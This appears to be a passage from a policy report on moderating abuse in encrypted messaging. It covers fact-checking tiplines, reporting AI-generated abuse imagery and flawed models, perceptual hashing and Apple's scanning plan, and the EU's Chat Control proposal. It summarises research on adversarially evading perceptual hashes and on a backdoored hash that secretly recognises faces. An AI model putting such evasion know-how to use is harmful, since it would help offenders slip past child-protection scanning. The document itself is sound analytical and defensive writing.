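Suppose someone receives a message about voting rules and forwards it to a tipline's WhatsApp number. Software compares it with everything the tipline has received. For images, it can use perceptual hashes. For text, a language model converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists, even in different languages. The software adds the message to the cluster it most resembles, or starts a new cluster if nothing is close enough. A fact-checker can then investigate the claim once and send the same answer to everyone who asked.

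*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) examines Checkpoint, a tipline that ran for four months around India's 2019 general election. Checkpoint received 157,995 messages, 82,676 of them distinct. The most common election claim was false advice telling voters to ask for a "challenge vote" if their names were missing from the electoral roll. People sent it in 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

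Many submissions contained nothing to fact-check. The researchers hired a journalist to examine the 559 text clusters with at least five different messages, and only 257 (46%) made claims that a fact-checker could investigate. Another 114 were advertising or spam.

To find out how much viral content the tipline caught, Kazemi and colleagues compared its submissions with messages from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. The tipline had received 67% of the images and 23% of the text messages that were shared at least 100 times in these groups. Published fact-checks from the same period matched only 10% of the viral text messages. Fact-checkers often look for rumours on open platforms such as Facebook and miss those that circulate mainly on WhatsApp.

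The tipline also received popular images early. Of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, about half reached the groups first, but among the most-shared tenth, about 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues also counted how often people shared an item in the public groups after someone had submitted it to the tipline. These later shares made up 38.9% of the total for images and 32% for text. If fact-checkers had instantly debunked every false item and WhatsApp had been able to block it, they could have prevented roughly this share of circulation. The real effect must have been much smaller, since checking takes time and a reply reaches only the person who asked. A list of debunked images could reach more people if their phones checked for matches, but that would be a form of on-device scanning.

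Public groups are not a representative sample of WhatsApp. Only a quarter of the tipline's image clusters matched anything in the public groups, which suggests that the tipline also captured rumours from private chats. Organisers had advertised Checkpoint widely during a closely followed election, so a permanent tipline might receive fewer submissions in a quieter year. Several of the researchers worked for Meedan, the non-profit that makes the tipline's software.

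A tipline is good for privacy because users choose what to submit and fact-checkers see nothing else. The original sender has no say in whether a message is submitted, but the same is true whenever someone shows a message to a friend.

### Whether fact-checks on WhatsApp change minds

Kazemi and colleagues measured how well a tipline finds rumours, which does not show whether people believe the replies. Field experiments in southern Africa provide some evidence on this, but they tested fact-checks sent to subscribers or volunteers rather than replies to individual questions.

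In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with a trusted civil society organisation in Zimbabwe that sent a newsletter over WhatsApp. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they randomised when subscribers received messages correcting rumours about the virus. Subscribers who had received the corrections knew more about the virus, and fewer of them broke lockdown rules. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) encouraged people in South Africa to follow regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for several months. Participants remembered the corrections and also became better at recognising false claims that the fact-checks had not covered.

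These results are more encouraging than those of the experiments in which people stopped opening media on WhatsApp. People seem to learn more from corrections of rumours than from seeing fewer rumours. But the Zimbabwean subscribers had signed up to hear from an organisation they trusted, and people who distrust fact-checkers are unlikely to subscribe or to write to a tipline.

### Which abuses people report

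User reports help operators find many kinds of abuse besides misinformation. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online service providers about how they detect abuse. More of them used user reports than automated content scanning or metadata analysis. They largely agreed that scanning was the most useful way to find sexual images of children, but considered it much less useful for other kinds of abuse. The survey recorded providers' opinions, not how much abuse each method caught.

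This pattern makes sense because whether a message is harassment often depends on who sent it and what happened before, information available to the recipient but not to a scanner. The victim also has a strong reason to report it. People who exchange images of child abuse do not report each other, but many of the images are copies that a scanner can recognise. Pfefferkorn also found that providers' reporting tools did not consistently cover every type of abuse, which providers could fix without changing encryption.

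### False reports, slow replies and willing groups

Franking can prove that a message is real, but not that the complaint about it is honest. A politician's supporters could all report a true story about corruption, and a system that acted on the number of complaints would then expose whoever sent it first. Liu and colleagues accept that a large enough group of dishonest users could do this to FACTS, and suggest that a person should review each message before the operator acts. Tyagi and colleagues raise the possibility of allowing a trace only after moderators have judged the content. Both safeguards depend on the judgement of an operator who may be under pressure from the same politician. A false submission to a tipline is less dangerous because it wastes a fact-checker's time but doesn't identify anyone or close an account.

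Delay is a bigger problem for tiplines. At Checkpoint, half of the submissions about a typical claim arrived within five hours of the first and 90% within about five days. If a fact-checker needed a day to investigate, at least half of the people who asked would have to wait for an answer. Many did wait, and users often wrote again when they had heard nothing. But if rumours in India spread as fast as they did in the simulation by Melo and colleagues, the answer may come after most people have seen the message. According to its *Connect with confidence*, Meta deals with a similar backlog by handling reports of the most severe harm first.

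User reports and tiplines both fail when everyone who receives the content wants it. If 30 people set up a private group to exchange abuse images, or to spread a conspiracy theory they all believe, nobody has a reason to complain, however few reports the system requires. Large groups that anyone can join are easier to monitor, because a researcher, journalist or police officer can join and report what they see. In a small group that admits only trusted members, the operator has to rely on what encryption leaves visible. Kamara and colleagues cite WhatsApp's 2021 statement that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child abuse material, using clues such as unencrypted profile pictures and group information. That figure counts suspected accounts, and nobody outside these groups knows how many similar accounts WhatsApp missed.

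## Reporting harm done with locally run models

If someone reports an abusive image made with a hosted model, the provider can search its logs, close the account used to make it and pass the details to the police. When a model runs on a private computer, no provider has an account or log to check. Image files sometimes record which model and software produced them, but *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, notes that people can often remove this record.

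A report can still lead to action against anything that has left the device, including copies of the image, the accounts that shared them and any altered model its maker has published. Victims may also know who was responsible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child exploitation in the United States. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

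### One report, and where it stalls

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in Britain hears that a classmate has used an ordinary photo of her to make a fake nude on his own computer. He shared it in an encrypted group chat, and someone copied it to a public website. She can use Report Remove, a service that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the children's helpline Childline.

1. She submits the image and can indicate that she believes it is fake.
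2. Childline's counsellors offer her support, and an IWF analyst decides whether the image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.
3. If it does, the IWF asks the website to remove it and adds its hash, or digital fingerprint, to a shared list.
4. Companies that use the list compare it with images on their own services, so they can remove copies and block new uploads.

The report may stall before the first step, because she needs a copy of the image or a link to it, and classmates who have seen it may not give her either. It may also stall at the second step, because analysts may not confirm that the material is illegal. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 (64%).

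A hash list protects people only on services that check it. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC shared a similar list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, while more than 2,000 companies had registered to send it reports. Using the list is voluntary. Britain is moving towards requiring such checks, and IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the communications regulator has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services.

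The copies in the encrypted chat are harder to reach because the operator cannot read the messages to compare them. The image stays there unless a member of the group reports it or software on the members' phones detects it.

Even if every website cooperates, the classmate still has the model and the original photo. A hash can identify copies of the first generated picture but not new pictures, so the girl would have to report each new one separately. If he had used a hosted model, the provider could have closed his account after the first report. With a local model, only someone who can deal with him in person, such as a parent, a teacher or the police, can stop him from making more.

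Removal also takes time. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the average image or video took 2.6 days to come down, by which time a victim's classmates could all have seen it.

Reporting works best when the victim has the images before they become public. The IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* describes a gang that took photos of pupils from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them and tried to blackmail the school. The IWF acted quickly to have uploads of the images blocked, which it could do without knowing which model the gang had used.

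### What the hotlines' figures count

American companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. About 170,000 of them, or 0.8%, came from the public. More than 5,700 came directly from victims, over twice as many as in 2024.

The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Few of the 2025 reports were about someone possessing or successfully generating an AI-made image:

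| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file with text prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
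| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received from companies in the first half of 2025. News coverage treated the total as a surge in AI-made images, but Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images, using a deliberately loose threshold that produced many false matches. The reporting form caused some of the confusion. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked the same "Generative AI" box whether they had found a newly generated image, a text request or an old photograph in training data.

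These reports were also of little use to investigators. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of the CyberTipline said she knew little about what was behind the surge. NCMEC has since seen Amazon's reports improve significantly.

Other problems make the figures too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files labelled just over 11,000. Companies either didn't recognise the rest as AI-generated or didn't tick the box to label them.

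The CyberTipline also underrepresents misuse of local models compared with hosted ones. A company can report a failed attempt to generate an image only if it runs the model and can see the attempt. No company sees failed attempts on a local model, and a successful one enters the figures only if someone finds the image. This gap probably matters, because IWF analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other that hosted models could make them traceable. Some forums ban people who try to use hosted models for this purpose.

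The IWF's own count is much smaller because its analysts assess the images themselves. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 realistic AI-made images for 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded. Analysts assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The IWF's other figure for 2025, 8,029, includes 3,443 videos, so it is not comparable with the 2026 figure.

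Analysts can no longer rely on an unnaturally polished look to identify AI images. Sometimes they recognise a fake only because they know the child and know the event never happened. They may therefore count a convincing fake of an unknown child as a photograph, which lowers the count of AI images. But one person can generate many images of the same child, so a rise in images doesn't necessarily mean a similar rise in victims or offenders.

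Report Remove's figures have a different weakness. They rely on the child's belief that an image is fake, and "faked" includes ordinary photo editing. The analyst confirms that the image is illegal but does not confirm that a model made it.

### Removing images of adults

Adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them without consent can use a service called StopNCII. The user selects an image on their own device, which computes a hash. The image stays on the device, and only the hash goes to participating platforms. In November 2025 the service was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The social network Bluesky was among the latest platforms to join.

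NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for images of people under 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos. Both services' totals count images that people wanted to protect, including genuine photographs and possibly images that were never leaked. They don't measure how many copies the platforms found.

The US Take It Down Act, which is separate from the service of the same name, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, say where the image is, state in good faith that it is non-consensual and give contact details. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against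 platforms that don't comply.

This gives victims a right they can use against a company that has not joined any hash-sharing scheme, and they don't have to prove who made the image or with which model. But the law is a poor fit for local generation. It criminalizes publishing the image or threatening to publish it, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it to himself has not committed the crime. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but this doesn't cover new fakes of the same person, which someone with a local model can produce faster than the victim can file requests.

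### A tipline for suspected deepfakes

Hotlines and hash lists are designed for images that nobody should share. Political deepfakes need a different response, because a fake speech is often legal and the public may need to know that it is fake.

In 2024 the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, launched the Deepfakes Analysis Unit. People use WhatsApp to send it audio or video they suspect is AI-generated. Its staff run the file through detection tools, look for other signs of manipulation and ask outside forensic experts about difficult cases. They can then answer the sender and publish their findings for other fact-checkers to use.

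The unit doesn't need to identify the model, so it makes no difference to the sender whether a clip came from a website or a private laptop. Its verdict can correct what people believe, but it doesn't remove the clip or reveal who made it. The share of submissions that turn out to be AI-made is also a poor guide to how common deepfakes are, because people send in only clips they already doubt and may never submit a convincing fake.

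The Indian election tipline that Kazemi and colleagues studied received most of the images that spread widely in public groups. If people submit deepfakes in the same way, a tipline should be good at finding viral ones. It will be much less useful against a scammer who phones one pensioner with a cloned voice and asks for money, unless she thinks to check before she pays.

### Reporting a model instead of an image

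People can still use a model to make more images after a picture it made is removed. If the model is available for download, reporting it to the site that hosts it could prevent many more images than reporting a single picture. Hugging Face and Civitai both let users flag models.

Such reports can supplement the hosts' own checks. Thorn, an American child protection charity, persuaded 11 AI companies to commit to safety principles. According to Thorn's *2025 impact report*, the companies reported that in the first year they had removed access to hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery.

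Flagging also depends on somebody objecting to the model. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, whose members had no reason to report them. Some of the models had been trained to imitate identified abuse victims. An analyst who finds such a model can still alert the police, and Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse material.

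Other reports describe a weakness in a model with legitimate uses, such as a safeguard that works in English but fails in another language. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes bringing this practice to AI. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass a report to every organisation that the flaw may affect. Passing reports on is especially important for open-weight models, because hundreds of products may depend on the same weights. Tse and colleagues warn that one unresolved flaw could cause failures in many of them at once.

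A developer has no connection to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it cannot fix flaws in them. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this helps only if users choose to adopt it. A company whose chatbot gives customers dangerous advice has good reason to update, but someone who uses the flaw to get such advice will keep the old version.

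Deciding what to publish about a flaw is harder for open-weight models than for software that can be patched. Describing a software flaw does limited damage once most users have installed the patch, but a description of how to exploit an open-weight model stays useful for as long as people have the old copies. Keeping the flaw secret would leave businesses unaware that their products need more protection. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of flaw and its severity, and to give the details only to developers, hosts and companies that run the model.

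Reports of harm are still useful after a model has been released, because the developer can correct the next model, other developers can test for the same problem, and hosts can add a warning or stop distributing the affected version. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies remain.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. An entry about a local model will often lack the model's name, which makes it hard to tell the developer anything useful. A series of similar entries can still reveal a new type of scam. Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers study logged misuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones.

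### Who would report each kind of misuse

| Misuse | Who might report it | What a report can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Political deepfakes | Viewers, journalists, the person depicted | A correction, a label or removal |
| Sexual images that someone has shared | The person depicted, a recipient | Removal, blocked copies, a police investigation |
| Sexual images that someone keeps privately | Almost nobody, unless another person sees the device | A police investigation |
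| Fraud and malicious code | Victims, banks, security firms | A stopped payment, a closed account, a public warning |
| Hazardous technical advice | Possibly a supplier or an acquaintance | An investigation, if the report comes in time |

Fraud is well suited to reporting because the victim has lost something and wants it back. A bank can stop a payment without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the scam message. Sexual blackmail is also well suited to reporting because the victim knows about the crime immediately, although shame or fear may keep them from reporting it. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender generated one to use as a threat.

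Reporting is weakest for abuse images that the maker never shares and for hazardous questions that someone asks a local model, because nobody else sees them. A laboratory supplier might report a strange order but would have no way of knowing that a model was involved.

### Privacy and false reports

A victim who reports an image usually has to let more people see it. Report Remove's analysts need to look at the picture to decide whether it is illegal. StopNCII and the Take It Down service avoid this by taking only a hash, and people can use the Take It Down service anonymously. A request under the Take It Down Act requires a name and contact details, which a victim may be reluctant to give to a website that profits from such images. Somebody else can send an image to a hotline without the depicted person's knowledge. This may be the quickest way to get it removed, but the depicted person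 doesn't get to decide whether to report it.

Greater privacy for the reporter makes mistakes harder to catch. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add it to the list of child abuse material. A service that receives only hashes can't review the images, so a user could submit the hash of a news photograph or an embarrassing but lawful picture of a politician. Platforms can guard against this by examining a match before they remove it, but then their moderators will see the victim's image. Errors on a shared list are also more serious than errors on one website, because every participating platform may act on them.

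The Take It Down Act creates a similar risk. A platform that misses the 48-hour deadline may face enforcement, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. The law gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting its removal. A cautious company will therefore tend to remove an image before investigating the request, particularly if it is too small to investigate every one. People who want to suppress satire or criticism can exploit this.

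Local models also make it easier to fabricate evidence for a false report. Someone could generate an abusive image and claim that a rival had sent it. On an encrypted service that uses message franking, the operator could check whether the rival's account had really sent the image. A hotline that receives only a screenshot cannot make this check. It can still have an illegal image removed quickly, whoever made it, but it should require much stronger evidence before accusing anyone of making it.

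## Scanning messages on the device

On-device scanning would let an encrypted messaging app check pictures against a list of hashes, as websites already do with uploads. The app would do this on the user's phone, before encrypting a picture or after decrypting it.

How much privacy users lose depends largely on whether the app tells anyone else about a match. Researchers have proposed a system that warns users about misinformation, and Apple once planned one that would report images of child abuse.

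### How a perceptual hash works

An ordinary hash, like the fingerprints in message franking, changes completely when a single pixel of a picture changes, so it can find exact copies but misses resized or recompressed ones. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like, so a slightly altered copy gets almost the same hash.

Facebook's PDQ is a typical example. It shrinks the picture, discards the colour and measures how strongly each of 256 coarse patterns of light and dark appears. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their 256 bits differ. Two copies of one photo may differ in a few positions, while unrelated photos usually differ in about half. PDQ's developers suggest treating up to 31 differences as a match.

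A higher cut-off catches more heavily altered copies but wrongly flags more unrelated pictures, as happened when Amazon used a loose cut-off to check its AI training data. Two random rows of 256 bits would almost never differ in 31 or fewer places, but real photos aren't random, and some look alike.

NCMEC began collecting hashes of abuse images in the early 2000s. According to Scheffler and Mayer, it expanded this work in 2008 after adopting PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that companies still use widely. Companies and researchers have since used or proposed hash matching for terrorist content, misinformation and suspicious links.

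Hash lists cover only pictures that somebody has already found, so recognising a new deepfake takes a classifier.

### Warning users about debunked images

Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed the following system:

1. WhatsApp collects hashes of images that fact-checkers have found to be false. It stores the list on every user's phone and updates it regularly.
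2. When someone is about to send an image, the app computes its hash and looks for it on the list.
3. If there is a match, the app shows a warning or refuses to send the image.
4. Otherwise, or if the user ignores the warning, the app encrypts the message and sends it as usual.
5. The recipient's app decrypts the image and checks it again. It can show a link to the fact-check and prevent further forwarding.

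To estimate how much this could achieve, the researchers looked for debunked images in public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics around Brazil's 2018 and India's 2019 elections. They used PDQ to find copies, checked the matches by hand and counted how often people shared each image before and after its first fact-check.

| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Public groups | 414 | 4,250 |
| Images shared in the groups | 34,109 | About 810,000 |
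| Different debunked images among them | 135 | 205 |
| Times people shared those images | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares that came after the fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

The Indian result depends heavily on one image, which people shared 1,089 times on WhatsApp after fact-checkers had debunked it online. Without that image, the figure falls to 71.7%.

These percentages cover only images that fact-checkers had examined and that the researchers managed to match. The system would have flagged about 900 images in Brazil (2.6% of all images in the groups) and 2,420 in India (0.3%). The true number of debunked images was probably higher, because fact-checkers often publish only an altered version of a false image, which makes it hard to match. The system cannot flag false images that no fact-checker has examined.

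Kazemi and colleagues suggested building the list from tipline submissions. They estimated that matching images and text on the device could then identify up to 40% of the misinformation shared in public groups. This figure is the rounded-up proportion of image posts that appeared after someone had sent the item to the tipline, so it is an upper limit that assumes instant fact-checking. It includes both true and false items. Its similarity to the Brazilian result is a coincidence.

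Neither study tested whether people would heed a warning. Some probably would, since many people forward false images in good faith. About 15% of the images that Reis and colleagues examined were about false health information, which people tend to pass on in case it helps someone. A committed propagandist would ignore the warning or use a local model to make a new image for the same claim.

This design has full client privacy as long as the result stays on the phone. Its list doesn't have to be secret, because the fact-checks are public. WhatsApp could publish each debunked image beside its hash, and outsiders could check that the list contained nothing else. But Reis and colleagues also suggest that the company could count matches and keep statistics on users who repeatedly send debunked images. The warning would then no longer be private, because the phone would report the user's matches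 to the company.

### Apple's plan to report abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's *CSAM Detection Technical Summary* (2021) describes a design meant to keep Apple from learning anything about an account until many of its photos matched.

1. **List.** Apple would take hashes from at least two child-protection organisations in different countries and keep only those that appeared on both organisations' lists. It would scramble, or "blind", these hashes with a secret key and store them on every iPhone. Users could not read the list.
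2. **Hash.** Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its hash with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that uses a neural network.
3. **Blinded matching.** The phone would combine the hash with the blinded list to make an encrypted "safety voucher", which contained a low-resolution copy of the photo. It would upload the voucher with the photo, without knowing whether there was a match.
4. **Threshold.** Apple's servers could open the outer layer of a voucher only if the photo matched. They could open the inner layer, and see the small copies, only after an account had about 30 matches.
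5. **Human review.** An Apple employee would look at the copies. If they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

Blinded matching works because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In simplified form, Apple turns a listed hash into a point *X* on an elliptic curve and stores α*X* on the phone, where α is a number only Apple knows. The phone turns its own photo's hash into a point *Y*, picks a random number β and sends Apple β*Y*. It locks the voucher with a key made from βα*X*. Apple multiplies β*Y* by α to get αβ*Y*, which gives the same key only if *X* and *Y* are the same point. Nobody has a practical way to recover α or β from these points, so the phone can't read the list and Apple can't read the hash of a photo that doesn't match.

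The threshold relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because many lines pass through any single point. Similarly, it takes 30 points to determine a certain type of curve, and with only 29, the curve could cross the axis anywhere. Each matching voucher would give Apple one point, and the place where the curve crosses the axis would be the key to the inner layer. Phones would also send occasional fake matches, so Apple could not tell how many real matches an account below the threshold had.

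Some child-protection groups welcomed the plan as a breakthrough, but many security researchers and civil liberties groups opposed it. Apple paused it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, the same day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to detect abuse images, the company said that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content.

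Apple intended to check stored photos, but the same method could run inside a messaging app. Scheffler and Mayer point out that it would then create an exception to end-to-end encryption for anything that matched. Academics, including Mayer, had independently proposed a similar protocol in 2021, and they too had reservations about using it.

### How a threshold reduces false accusations

Suppose the hash wrongly matches one harmless photo in a million, and someone has 10,000 harmless photos. The expected number of false matches is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01. The chance of at least one is

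1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If a single match were enough for a report, a service with a billion such users would wrongly report about 10 million of them.

When false matches are rare and independent, the chance of at least *t* of them is roughly λ^*t* / *t*!, where λ is the expected number. For three matches, this is 0.01³ / 6, or about 1.7 in ten million. If the same service required three matches before flagging someone, it would wrongly flag about 165 people instead of 10 million.

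The benefit is smaller for people with more photos:

| Harmless photos | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.7 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion per year. At a false match rate of one in a million, a threshold of five matches would achieve that for an account with 10,000 photos, and a threshold of 15 would achieve it for an account with a million. Apple's threshold of 30 therefore left a large margin for error, but it also meant that Apple would not report someone who had uploaded 29 known abuse images.

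The calculation assumes that false matches are independent, which is often untrue of real photos. People take several nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and if one resembles a listed image, the others probably do too. Suppose the 10,000 photos consist of groups of three near-copies, and all three match whenever one does. There are then only about 3,333 independent chances of a false match, but each false match comes with two others. The probability of reaching the threshold rises from 1.7 in ten million to about 1 in 300, an increase of about 20,000 times.

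A threshold gives even less protection against errors that someone causes deliberately. If someone can make harmless-looking pictures that match the list and get them into another person's photo library, they can make 30 as easily as three. The victim then depends on the human reviewer. A low accidental error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will perform once people try to fool it.

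### What happens when people try to fool the hash

Researchers have repeatedly found that perceptual hashes miss images they should catch and flag images they shouldn't. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye showed that 99.9% of the images they tested could be altered to evade a scanner while still looking much the same to a person. Loosening the cut-off to make evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large service.

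Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues examined Apple's image hash, NeuralHash, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). They could alter a picture so that it no longer matched the original, and they could make unrelated pictures match. They also found that a hash reveals something about what its picture shows, which matters if a system sends hashes to a company. Programmers had already found a version of NeuralHash in the iPhone's software in August 2021 and soon produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple responded that this was not the final version and that its servers would check every match with a second, secret hash.

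A scanner on a phone is particularly vulnerable because anyone can study it on a device they own. A website, by contrast, can keep its scanner on its own servers and notice when somebody tests it repeatedly.

Despite these results, hash matching would catch some people. Companies find large numbers of known abuse images on unencrypted services, so many people who share them evidently take few precautions. A scanner would mostly catch these people, while organised groups could adapt and pass on what they learned.

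### Objections to reporting from the device

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), the best-known case against such systems, argues that client-side scanning creates serious risks for everyone and offers limited help to the police. Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security experts wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern cryptography.

One of their objections is that users can't inspect a list of child abuse hashes, and a hash doesn't show what the original picture was. A government could add the hash of a protest poster, and the phone would look for that too.

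The scanning software could also have a hidden purpose. In a 2023 study, Jain, Crețu and colleagues trained a perceptual hash that detected copies of known images normally but also recognised a chosen person's face 67% of the time. Someone who tested only how well it detected copies would not have noticed.

Abelson and colleagues also expected governments to demand broader scanning once the software was on every phone. Searching for terrorist propaganda or political material might take only a new list of what to look for, and searching everything people store, rather than just the photos they share, might take only a small change in the code. Companies could previously refuse such demands by explaining that they had no way to search users' phones, but they could no longer say this after building the software.

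Some evidence supports this concern. Hash matching on unencrypted services started with child abuse images and later spread to terrorist content, and the WhatsApp proposal by Reis and colleagues would extend hash matching to misinformation. This does not prove that a scanner for abuse images would become a tool of political censorship. But law and company policy would set the limits on its use, and both can change much faster than the technology.

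The third objection is that a scanner gives criminals and foreign intelligence services another piece of software to attack, on the phones of ministers and journalists as well as suspects. Someone who took control of the list or the reporting channel could search many people's phones at once. With ordinary end-to-end encryption, an attacker who breaks into the operator's servers still can't read the messages.

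### Replies from child-protection bodies and GCHQ

Child-protection organisations argue that this debate gives too little weight to victims. A victim can suffer again each time someone shares a picture of their abuse, sometimes for decades, and only a system that recognises known images can find the copies at scale. The IWF said in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images was effective, protected privacy and was already in use, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

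The services that already use matching are mainly ones whose operators can read the content. Whether matching preserves privacy depends on the design. Apple's cryptography would have hidden harmless photos well, except for any false matches in flagged accounts.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson gave a more technical reply in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent intelligence agency, GCHQ. They wrote that the paper was not government policy. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, but accepted that it needed more work.

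Levy and Robinson argued that people on both sides treated online child abuse as a single problem. Two offenders who exchange old images, an adult who grooms a child and teenagers who share pictures of each other behave differently, so each situation needs its own response. Hash matching might help with the old images, but it can't detect grooming, which happens mostly in text.

To prevent misuse of the secret list, they suggested having several child-protection groups in different countries control it and add an image only if all of them approved. A government would then have to corrupt or coerce every group to secretly add a protest poster. This is a good safeguard against secret additions, and Apple's plan had a weaker version of it. But the safeguard doesn't prevent a parliament from openly passing a law that requires companies to search for something else.

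### Proving what a secret list contains

Cryptographers have also looked for ways to let outsiders check a list without seeing it. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed three kinds of proof for systems like Apple's:

- **Approval.** Users can verify that named outside groups have approved the exact list on their phones. If the operator adds even one hash without the groups' agreement, the check fails.
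- **Absence.** The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- **Notification.** If the system wrongly flags someone's content, that person will eventually find out. A delay allows time to investigate genuine matches.

These proofs would make it harder to misuse the list unnoticed. But a proof of absence covers only pictures somebody thinks to ask about, and a proof of approval is only as reliable as the groups that give it. The researchers themselves say that technology alone can't resolve the problem of trust. In a survey from the same year, Scheffler and Mayer concluded that systems that disclose users' encrypted content did not yet offer enough assurance to be deployed.

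### The EU's child sexual abuse regulation

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would oblige online services to detect child abuse images and grooming. Opponents call it "Chat Control". The original draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which companies would have had to scan on users' devices (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

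The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to such a law. In November 2023, Parliament chose a much narrower version, in which a judge could order a company to search only the accounts of specific people or groups under reasonable suspicion. The governments took two more years to choose their version. Denmark, which chaired the Council in late 2025, tried to revive mandatory scanning, even for encrypted services, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. More than 400 scientists objected in an open letter. According to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*, they doubted that scanning people's devices would significantly reduce the spread of abuse images, and recommended education, better-trained reporting offices and targeted searches instead.

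In November 2025, the governments gave up on requiring scanning and decided that companies should be allowed to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Negotiations with Parliament began on 9 December.

#### The temporary law

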